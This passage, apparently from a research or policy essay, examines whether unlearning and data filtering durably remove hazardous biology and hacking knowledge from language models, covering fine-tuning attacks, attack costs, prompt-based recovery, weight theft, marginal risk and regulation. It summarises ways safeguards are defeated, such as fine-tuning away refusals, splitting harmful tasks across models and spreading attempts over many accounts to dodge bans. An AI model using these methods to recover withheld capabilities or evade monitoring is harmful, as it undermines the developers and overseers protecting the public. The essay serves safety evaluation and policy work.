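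A thorough search must also include attacks other than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defences built to resist fine-tuning failed against simpler attacks that don't use it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) note in *TAMPERTEST* that a model that withstands 400 steps of an attack is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end with the same score. They test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiply the model's error rate on WMDP biology by its general ability at each test, and combine the results into one figure.

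TAR came last of 11 models on this measure. It revealed little hazardous knowledge but had lost most of its general ability. The top two models had no special protection. A small model that never learned much biology makes many errors on WMDP, so it can score well without resisting attacks. The combined figure also doesn't show the step at which a model crosses the threshold, which a certificate needs. Testing every 100 steps is too infrequent to find that step, since a single step did much of the damage in Che and colleagues' attacks.

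### Models that never learned

The most promising results so far come from models trained without the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

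The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list the team had compiled from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then determined which flagged documents to keep. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

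The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On WMDP biology questions that gave no answer options, they scored at chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, which is listed as representation rerouting in Che and colleagues' comparison.

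This evidence is still fairly thin by the standards of Qi and colleagues. The defence's own inventors carried out the attack, using four fine-tuning runs at one learning rate. An attack on the activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it didn't work on questions without options, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models how to take the test. Even so, there is better reason to believe this result than the claims for TAR, because a model that was never trained on the text has much less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

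It is unclear how far the result extends, because the models were small by current standards and were not trained to act as assistants. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and note that larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from fewer examples.

In a different kind of test, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers and asked the filtered models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtering failed this test because the models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

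A model's ignorance therefore gives little protection against an attacker who already has the right document, but it may help more against one who has to find it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, though the researchers knew of no direct test on large ones.

Filtering can't help a developer who discovers a dangerous capability after training. But a filtered model is close to the reference model that unlearning is meant to imitate, so its resistance gives a rough idea of how much protection perfect removal could provide.

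### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, may offer a way to approach that level after training. Lee and colleagues began with small models that knew both English and Korean, and treated Korean as the capability to remove. They trained one of these models to imitate a reference model that had seen only English, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. They also trained a new model with random starting weights to imitate the same reference model.

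During later fine-tuning on Korean, the first student relearned the language quickly, while the new student learned it about as slowly as the reference model. The two students had behaved almost identically beforehand, so output tests could hardly have distinguished them.

A developer normally has no reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. A student with random starting weights picked up the abilities that the teacher still showed, but much less of what it had merely hidden. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, computes

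$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is undamaged, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 almost nothing of it remains. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

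The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO made a model with two billion weights more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by almost five points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. If they are right, a developer who wants the full benefit must pay for something close to a second training run.

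### What 10,000 steps cost

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the computing cost is small. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, according to the standard approximation that Ehghaghi and colleagues use. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, so the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* required

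$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (305 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

Suppose that a modern AI chip sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for 2.50 dollars an hour. The attack then takes a little under nine hours of chip time and costs about 22 dollars. Spreading the work over several chips would shorten the wait without changing the bill much. The same assumptions give the cost of other runs on this model:

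| Training run | Tokens | Time on one chip | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, roughly where outsiders break the best defences added after training | 9 million | 16 minutes | 0.66 |
| 10,000 steps, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 9 hours | 22 |
| 40 attacks of that length, to search for good settings | 12 billion | 15 days | 880 |
| The original training | 550 billion | 1.8 years | 40,000 |

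Filtering thus raised the cost of a single attack from less than a dollar to more than 22 dollars. The experiment stopped there, so how much more is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that such an attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

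No certificate for this model could guarantee a recovery cost above the 40,000 dollars in the last row, because an attacker with that much money, suitable text and the necessary skill could train an equivalent model without using the published one. The longest attack used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training, so the tested budget is far below that limit. For a model with a hundred times as many active weights, an attack using the same text would take a hundred times as many operations but still cost only about 2,200 dollars.

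If UNDO worked on this model as well as it did in the small experiments, full-strength treatment would cost the defender $24,000 to $32,000, far more than the attacker would pay. That might still be worth spending, but only if attackers face some obstacle besides the cost of computing.

### Are data and skill the real barrier?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data could be that obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection of relevant documents. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, so they estimate that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert effort. Data on real weapons might be even harder to obtain than this fairly harmless proxy.

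The 200,000 dollars probably overstates the cost to an attacker, because it includes writing and checking thousands of exam questions. The biology forget set consists of published research papers, so an attacker would mainly need to know which ones to collect. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a meaningful bottleneck.

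Whether the attacker needs such data depends on whether the developer hid the capability or removed it. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten unrelated examples to undo RMU, so an attacker doesn't need specialist data against a model like that. That need arises only when the knowledge is really gone and the attacker has to teach it again. This is the best argument for removing a capability rather than suppressing it, because the attacker could then need a collection of specialist texts instead of a few harmless sentences.

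But an attacker who has the library may not need to fine-tune the model, because the open-book test showed that a filtered model can answer questions about a document in its prompt. Fine-tuning matters to this attacker mainly when the material is too long or scattered to fit in a prompt, or when a task depends on background knowledge that no single document contains.

The skill an attacker needs can be divided similarly, into skill at fine-tuning and knowledge of the subject. The need for fine-tuning skill is a weak barrier because toolkits such as TamperBench already automate the search for settings. The need for subject knowledge is a stronger barrier because an automated search requires a score to optimize, and a novice can't easily tell whether a model's answers about an unfamiliar laboratory procedure are correct. An evaluator who uses WMDP has an answer key, which makes the test attack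 easier than a real one in this respect.

A certificate should therefore state the data and expertise it assumes the attacker has as carefully as it states the computing budget. None of these experiments varied data quality or the attacker's knowledge of the subject while holding computing power fixed, so any figure for how much a lack of either would hinder recovery is currently a guess.

### A model certificate

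A certificate for a filtered or unlearned version of the 6.9-billion-weight model might read as follows. The thresholds are invented, and the budget comes from the calculation above.

1. *File.* This certificate covers the 16-bit weights with the attached digital fingerprint. The developer declares that it knows of no key, prompt or rearrangement that restores the capability.
2. *Result.* After every attack listed, in every question format listed, accuracy on WMDP biology was at most 40%, and at most 3 points above that of a reference model after the same attack.
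3. *Attacker.* The testers held the weights, could change them, and knew how the developer had made the file.
4. *Budget.* Each attack had 40 runs of up to $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations (about 880 dollars in all at 2.50 dollars per chip-hour), 305 million tokens of published research, and two weeks of work by one fine-tuning expert and one biologist.
5. *Conduct of the tests.* Outside testers chose the settings and reported the worst run. Each attack succeeded on a comparable model that had the capability. The developer's changes had cost at most 2 points on MMLU overall and 5 on any one subject.
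6. *Exclusions.* The certificate does not cover larger budgets, unlisted attacks, or prompts that contain the hazardous information.

The second line is in the past tense because it records what happened in the tests. Saltzer and Schroeder defined "certify" as checking the "accuracy, correctness, and completeness" of a protection mechanism, and no list of attacks on a language model can be complete. A regulator that wants a forecast could require a safety margin, such as tests at ten times the budget of the attacker it has in mind.

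The fourth line gives the budget in operations as well as dollars because prices change. If chip time became ten times cheaper, the same attacks would cost 88 dollars, and many more people could afford them. The test results would still be accurate, but a regulator who had accepted them as sufficient would have to reconsider.

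## What a white-box certificate leaves out once weights are public

Attackers can read and change an open-weight model's weights, so an evaluator can assume this access without appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle or to caution. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for example, gives the download site for all 975 billion of Inkling's weights and lists the hardware that will run the model. A white-box certificate therefore assumes the right attacker, but it describes one file on one date, and much of the danger depends on things outside that file.

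### Putting knowledge back through the prompt

A language model can use information in its prompt that it never met in training, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this ability defeats unlearning as a way to control what people do with a model. By "ununlearning" they mean using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If $M$ is the original model, $U$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about the removed subject, the attacker looks for a text $c$ such that

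$$U(c + x) \approx M(x).$$

They illustrate this with a model that knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer forbids the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly, a user can still restore it by telling the model that some new word means a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the parts as well, but without "big" or "striped" the model could no longer reason about zebras.

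Even exact unlearning doesn't help, because a model that had never heard of tigers would be just as easy to instruct. Comparison with a reference model doesn't help either. Both models answer equally well once they have the definition, so the difference between their scores is zero.

The paper makes its argument without experiments, and how strong that argument is depends on how much the user has to supply. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but supplying a capability that rests on hundreds of laboratory findings might take a small library. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that biology is often like this, because models learn many specific protocols and results from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. The company admits that a model with strong general reasoning might still work out what its developer withheld.

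Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and replies. They expect filters to be imperfect, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Filters protect an open-weight model even less, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

### Does ignorance slow anyone down?

The usual reply is that a user has to know what to put in the prompt. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, the researchers supplied the right abstract, but a novice would have to find it, recognise it as the right one and notice if the model misread it. Nobody seems to have tested directly how much this slows a user of a large model.

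*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as possible, partly by training it to use a web browser. In biology, most of the improvement came from the browser and from removing the model's refusals. In cybersecurity, the browser barely mattered, because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something that helped in only 4%. A certificate based on questions the model answers without outside help could therefore understate the danger much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

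These experiments don't show how much protection a lack of biology knowledge would give, because gpt-oss-120b already knew biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's training data, but it still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker may also be able to get knowledge from a stronger hosted model by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. An open-weight model without refusals could then assemble the answers. A certificate for the open-weight model would not cover the two models used together.

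A direct test would give novices the same search tool and either a filtered model or an otherwise identical unfiltered one, then compare how far they got. Until someone runs that test, a certificate could at least report separate scores for the model alone, with a search tool, and with the right documents supplied. The gap between the last two scores would show roughly how much protection the difficulty of searching provides.

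### One recovery is enough

Published weights have no equivalent of Kerckhoffs's replaceable key. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that a developer cannot withdraw every copy or ensure that each one receives a safety update.

Attackers can also share what they recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, show why most users' lack of skill or motive offers limited protection. Their framework, a joint project of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, ranks attackers from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources like those of a model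 developer. A capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

The budget that matters is therefore that of the most capable attacker who is willing to publish. If person $i$ has budget $b_i$, and $P$ is the set of people who would share a recovered model, then the effective budget of person $i$ is

$$\max\Big(b_i,\ \max_{j \in P} b_j\Big).$$

Suppose that 9,999 people would each spend 50 dollars to recover a capability, and one team would spend 5,000 dollars and post the result. The average budget is about 50 dollars. A certificate that holds against attacks of up to 1,000 dollars is right that each of the 9,999 would fail alone, but once the team succeeds and posts its result, all of them can use it. Having more teams also makes a success more likely. If 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one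 succeeds is 88%.

People are willing to share models without refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fewer people might publish a model with restored weapons knowledge, and a government that recovered that knowledge would have reasons to keep it secret. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to assume the richest attacker in the world, but should assume one with a much larger budget than an ordinary user's.

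The size of the largest models also limits how widely a recovered capability can spread. Inkling needs at least two terabytes of graphics memory in its 16-bit format, or 600 gigabytes in a compressed one, so few people could run a recovered copy at home. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But a company that rents out computing power could run the model for others, and small models need far less memory.

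Because nobody can undo a release, developers have begun to widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model under controlled conditions, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines proposes a stage in which users can fine-tune a model while the company still hosts it, so that the company can monitor users and revoke their access. Such a stage might reveal an easy way to recover a removed capability while the developer can still act on it, but it is less likely to expose a serious attacker, who can wait for the download.

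### When attackers have another model to use

A budget in dollars also buys more each year. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. On tasks that two comparable models both solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, cost $12.50. These figures cover only the cost of running a model, and an attacker also has to pay to recover the capability.

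The attacker may not need to recover anything if another downloadable model already has the capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) bases its analysis on marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technology, such as web search, already allow. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement by early 2025 that this was the right way to judge the risks of openness.

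The argument puts a cap on what a certificate is worth. Let $s_0$ be the original model's score on the dangerous capability, $s_U$ the unlearned model's score after the strongest attack within the budget, and $s_{\text{alt}}$ the best score attackers can get from a model that is already public. By publishing the unlearned model in place of the original, the developer lowers the best score available to attackers by

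$$\max(s_0, s_{\text{alt}}) - \max(s_U, s_{\text{alt}}).$$

With invented scores of 70 for the original and 40 for the unlearned model, the benefit depends heavily on the alternative:

| Best existing alternative | Best available if the developer releases the original | Best available if the developer releases the unlearned model | Benefit of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
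| 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The benefit of removing a capability can shrink quickly after release. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for general ability. If a developer removes a hacking skill that today's best closed models have, another open-weight model may therefore have it within a year. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances two closed models made in April 2026.

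Judging removal by its marginal effect can also lead every developer to skip it. Suppose two developers each plan to publish a model that scores 70, and no public model comes close. If only one removes the capability, attackers will use the other model, so each developer can correctly say that acting alone would achieve nothing. If both remove it, the best available score falls to 40. They have to do this before either capable model is public.

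### Objections to marginal risk

If ten releases in a row each score three points above the best earlier model, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the available capability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on marginal risk, warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues make the same point and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

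Developers use one another's releases as baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as one of three baselines for a programming model. Meta's model generally scored at or below the others, so it did not raise the baseline. Comparing each model with the latest release cannot prevent the baseline from rising gradually, but a fixed ceiling would.

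Another objection concerns the burden of proof. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found that the evidence of added risk was weak for several kinds of misuse and asked for more research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) replies that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when release has "no undo button". The two positions are compatible, since weak evidence of a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

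Two models with equal scores can also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its users, repair a weakness and withdraw the model, so its capability is less useful to an attacker than the same capability in a model whose weights the attacker holds. One open-weight model may also be easier to run or adapt than another. Thinking Machines therefore considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

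Marginal risk is a good guide to how much removal would achieve on the day of release, but it doesn't show whether removal worked. A developer should report marginal risk separately, with a date and the names of the models compared. Otherwise a failed unlearning attempt could pass because somebody else had released a more dangerous model.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

The most detailed published test of an open-weight model before release addressed both absolute and marginal risk. To assess absolute risk, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly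 advance the biological capabilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't train an equivalent model from scratch. That budget is more than a thousand times the $880 in the model certificate set out earlier.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks, using the web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, using a computer terminal.

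| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Against o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the "High" level | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the others | Behind |
| Against open-weight models | Generally the most capable | Not compared |
| Main remaining weakness | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Completed no attack on a simulated network without hints |

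SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the biology version performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that neither version had reached the "High" level, and the company released the model.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated the alternatives and overstated how much gpt-oss-120b would add. That is the safer direction for an error, but they could also have erred in the other direction. They acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try retraining the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who retrained it on them might get further.

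This test measured how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model, whether the knowledge was already in the weights or came from the new training or the web. It did not measure whether unlearning had worked, but it is more useful for a release decision because it includes the outside knowledge that a certificate of removal leaves out.

### Practice since then

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that they knew of hostile fine-tuning before release only for gpt-oss. An August 2026 version of their paper repeats the statement, but it was out of date by then.

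Before releasing Inkling in July, Thinking Machines fine-tuned it and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests. The company reports that these variants remained comparable to existing open-weight models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. This test was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed the refusals but did not train the models to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. It is therefore better evidence of what the models already knew than of what an attacker could teach them.

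Meta left hostile fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most users, but the assumption fails if even one expert publishes a modified copy. Meta calls fine-tuning tests valuable and plans to explore them in the future.

| Model | Hostile fine-tuning reported before release | What the fine-tuning was for |
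|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Removing refusals and raising dangerous capabilities |
| Code World Model | No | Not applicable |
| Inkling | Yes | Removing refusals |

Recommendations for testing open-weight models are now ahead of practice. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning necessary for any open release of a leading model, but when they describe Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, they don't say whether its evaluations included one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that assessing the worst case requires studying malicious fine-tuning, but that it remains unclear how to estimate it rigorously.

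Even these tests may miss attacks that take less effort. Experiments in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* support Kuo and colleagues' finding that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no training, such as manipulated prompts. A developer who reports only fine-tuning attacks could therefore overestimate the effort an attacker needs.

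## Whether hosted models should meet the same standard

Most people who use a hosted model can only send it prompts, so a test in which the evaluator changes the weights assumes an attacker the model may never face. There are four arguments for requiring hosted models to pass such a test anyway: attackers can steal the weights, some customers can change them through a fine-tuning service, the developer may publish them later, and engineers test safety-critical structures beyond the loads they expect. Each argument applies to at least some models, but they don't all justify the same test.

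### Weight theft

A thief who copies the weights, like someone who downloads an open-weight model, faces no filters or monitoring and has no account to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines this kind of theft. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defines five levels of security.

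RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends this framework to technical know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is in code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A private unlearning method is this kind of know-how, so it may leak even if the weights stay secure.

The likelihood of weight theft depends on the developer's security and on who wants the model. RAND suggests that most leading developers might already be taking the measures needed at the lower security levels. The AI Lab Watch commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* objects that companies don't seem to be planning seriously for weight theft. Both could be right, since the lower levels are meant to stop only weaker attackers. Even a modest risk adds up over time. If the chance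 of theft were 5% a year, a model hosted for three years would have about a 14% chance of being stolen.

A certificate that covers theft needs a much larger attack budget than one that covers ordinary users. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to protect their models against, among others, a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation. Such a team would be very unlikely to limit itself to the $880 of computing in the model certificate set out earlier.

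A thief who steals the modified model may also find the original on the same servers. A certificate meant to cover theft should therefore state whether the developer has securely deleted the original and, if not, how it protects the remaining copies.

Opponents of a white-box standard can argue that better security protects against theft more reliably than an edit that fine-tuning may undo. Supporters can reply that security sometimes fails, and that removing the capability would still help once the weights are stolen. Both arguments are sound, but the second requires an unlearning method that withstands a well-resourced attacker, and nobody has demonstrated one that also keeps the model useful.

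### Fine-tuning services and later release

Che and colleagues cite fine-tuning services and leaks as reasons to test models by altering their weights. They point to an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a hosted model.

A provider can check a customer's training examples for hazardous material, but that check would probably have passed the ten harmless examples that Łucki and colleagues used to undo most of RMU's effect. The provider could also test each customised copy before serving it, or apply unlearning again after the customer's training. Repeating the unlearning would take computing time for every customer and might damage the skills they had paid to add.

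The evaluator should test the whole service by submitting hostile and harmless examples for fine-tuning, under the same limits as a customer, and then attacking the resulting model. A customer is a weaker attacker than someone who holds the weights, because a customer can't delete chosen weights or edit activations, and may not control the training settings. If the evaluator has already fine-tuned the weights directly and failed to recover the capability, an attack through the service is less likely to succeed.

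Later publication is easier to deal with. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers consider hosting a model first, to learn about its effects before making the weights available. A certificate that assumes attackers can only send prompts would be inadequate once the weights are published, so the developer needs a new one by then. The model doesn't have to meet the open-weight standard while it is still hosted, but a developer who intends to publish should run the weight-level tests early, since a failure might mean training a new model on filtered data.

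### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should test language models with harsher attacks than they expect in use, just as designers in safety engineering make buildings able to bear several times their intended load.

The analogy only partly works. Putting a heavier load on a floor is like sending a model ten times as many prompts, but fine-tuning is a different kind of attack, more like sawing through a beam, because it changes the weights. A building that would collapse without one of its beams can still be safe if nobody can reach the beam, and a hosted model that would regain the capability after fine-tuning can still be safe if attackers can't change its weights.

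A better reason to attack the weights of a hosted model is that the results usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve. This makes such attacks useful for measurement, but it doesn't mean a hosted model should have to pass them. If a model resists prompt attacks but not changes to its weights, as the one treated with representation rerouting did, this suggests that much of the knowledge is still there, though it doesn't prove that any prompt could bring it out. The developer should therefore try more prompt attacks and shouldn't rely on unlearning alone.

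NIST recommends a similar use of extra access. If testers have less time or expertise than a real attacker, it suggests compensating by giving them more access to the model or an easier task. It also advises developers to consider a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk they estimate and the risk they may face, because attackers will keep learning after release. Companies that sign the EU code likewise agree to allow a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or people get around its safeguards. A developer could meet either expectation with longer tests or stricter thresholds, without assuming that every user holds the weights.

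### Monitoring, filters and account bans

The main argument against a white-box standard is that a user attacks a whole service, and the weights are only one part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups a service's protections by purpose. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful results, access safeguards keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

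A simple calculation shows how these protections can work together. Suppose an attacker needs 500 attempts to find a prompt that works, and the provider has an independent 1% chance of noticing each attempt and banning the account. The chance of completing all 500 from one account is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%.$$

But if the attacker spreads the attempts over 20 accounts, each account has a 78% chance of getting through its 25 attempts without a ban. The attacker would lose only four or five accounts and could replace them. Bans therefore protect the model well only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can link accounts belonging to the same person. An evaluator who looked only at the weights would miss all of this and could fail a model that is safe as deployed.

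A white-box standard could also lead developers to accept edits that do harm, such as the loss of fluency seen with TAR or of introductory virology knowledge seen with RMU. Biologists and security staff who need the lost skills would suffer most.

Filters also interfere with legitimate work, but a developer can adjust them more easily. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic can loosen a filter, or lift it for a particular customer, without retraining the model.

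Supporters of the white-box standard reply that safeguards outside the weights are unreliable too. NIST warns that protections against misuse are "often brittle", and a thief with the weights escapes every filter and ban. Supporters also argue that a certificate's limits on damage would rule out the harmful edits.

Those limits would also make passing much harder, since Proud and Fram found no method that was both selective and durable, even for harmless skills. If regulators required hosted models to pass a white-box test, most developers who needed to remove a dangerous capability would currently have to either withhold the model or train a new one on filtered data. Such a requirement may be justified for an exceptionally dangerous capability, but it's hard to justify when the service's other protections work and the weights are secure.

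### Absent, or out of reach?

Much of this disagreement disappears once a developer says whether it is claiming that the capability is absent or that users can't reach it. AI Lab Watch makes a similar distinction between showing that a system has no dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous biology capabilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them.

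| | "The capability is absent" | "Users cannot reach it" |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | The weights | The service, including its filters and account checks |
| Main evidence | Attacks that change the weights, with a reference model for comparison | Attacks on the live service, using the access its users have |
| If fine-tuning a test copy recovers the capability | The claim fails | The claim may still hold, unless users can fine-tune |
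| If a filter breaks | The claim still holds | The claim may fail |
| If someone steals the weights | The claim still holds, up to the tested budget | The claim no longer protects anyone from the thief |

Anthropic's November 2026 release shows the difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

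An ordinary user of Fable may be unable to get help that a Mythos customer gets, but Anthropic has only restricted access to the capability and doesn't claim to have removed it. A certificate of removal for Fable would be wrong even if every prompt attack failed, because Mythos customers can still use the capability. A certificate of restricted access could be correct, but it would have to specify which users it covers and include checks on how Anthropic vets applicants. It would also depend on Anthropic keeping the weights secure.

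Separate levels of access let a developer help a hospital's security team with a software flaw while refusing a criminal who asks the same question, provided it can tell the two apart. If the developer removes the knowledge from the model, the model can't help either of them.

Developers can make their claims easier to check by publishing more than one score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both before and after safety measures are added. For an unlearned model, this should mean testing at least the original model, the unlearned weights without filters, and the complete service. If their scores after attack are 70%, 65% and 27%, the service's other protections account for most of the drop, whereas if they are 70%, 29% and 27%, unlearning does. Publishing only the final 27% would hide this difference, which matters a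 great deal if somebody steals the weights and runs them without the service's protections.

### What current rules and guidance ask

The EU code comes closest to requiring weight-level tests. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. Companies may comply with the Act without following the code. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

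The code's signatories agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and to take into account how they release the model. They also agree to match the skill of the relevant attackers when they test what a model can do. For an open-weight model that relies on unlearning, the natural reading is that the developer has to test whether fine-tuning undoes it. The code leaves more room for judgement about a hosted model without a fine-tuning service. Evaluators should get access to activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards "as appropriate", and the company must consider the security risks of that access.

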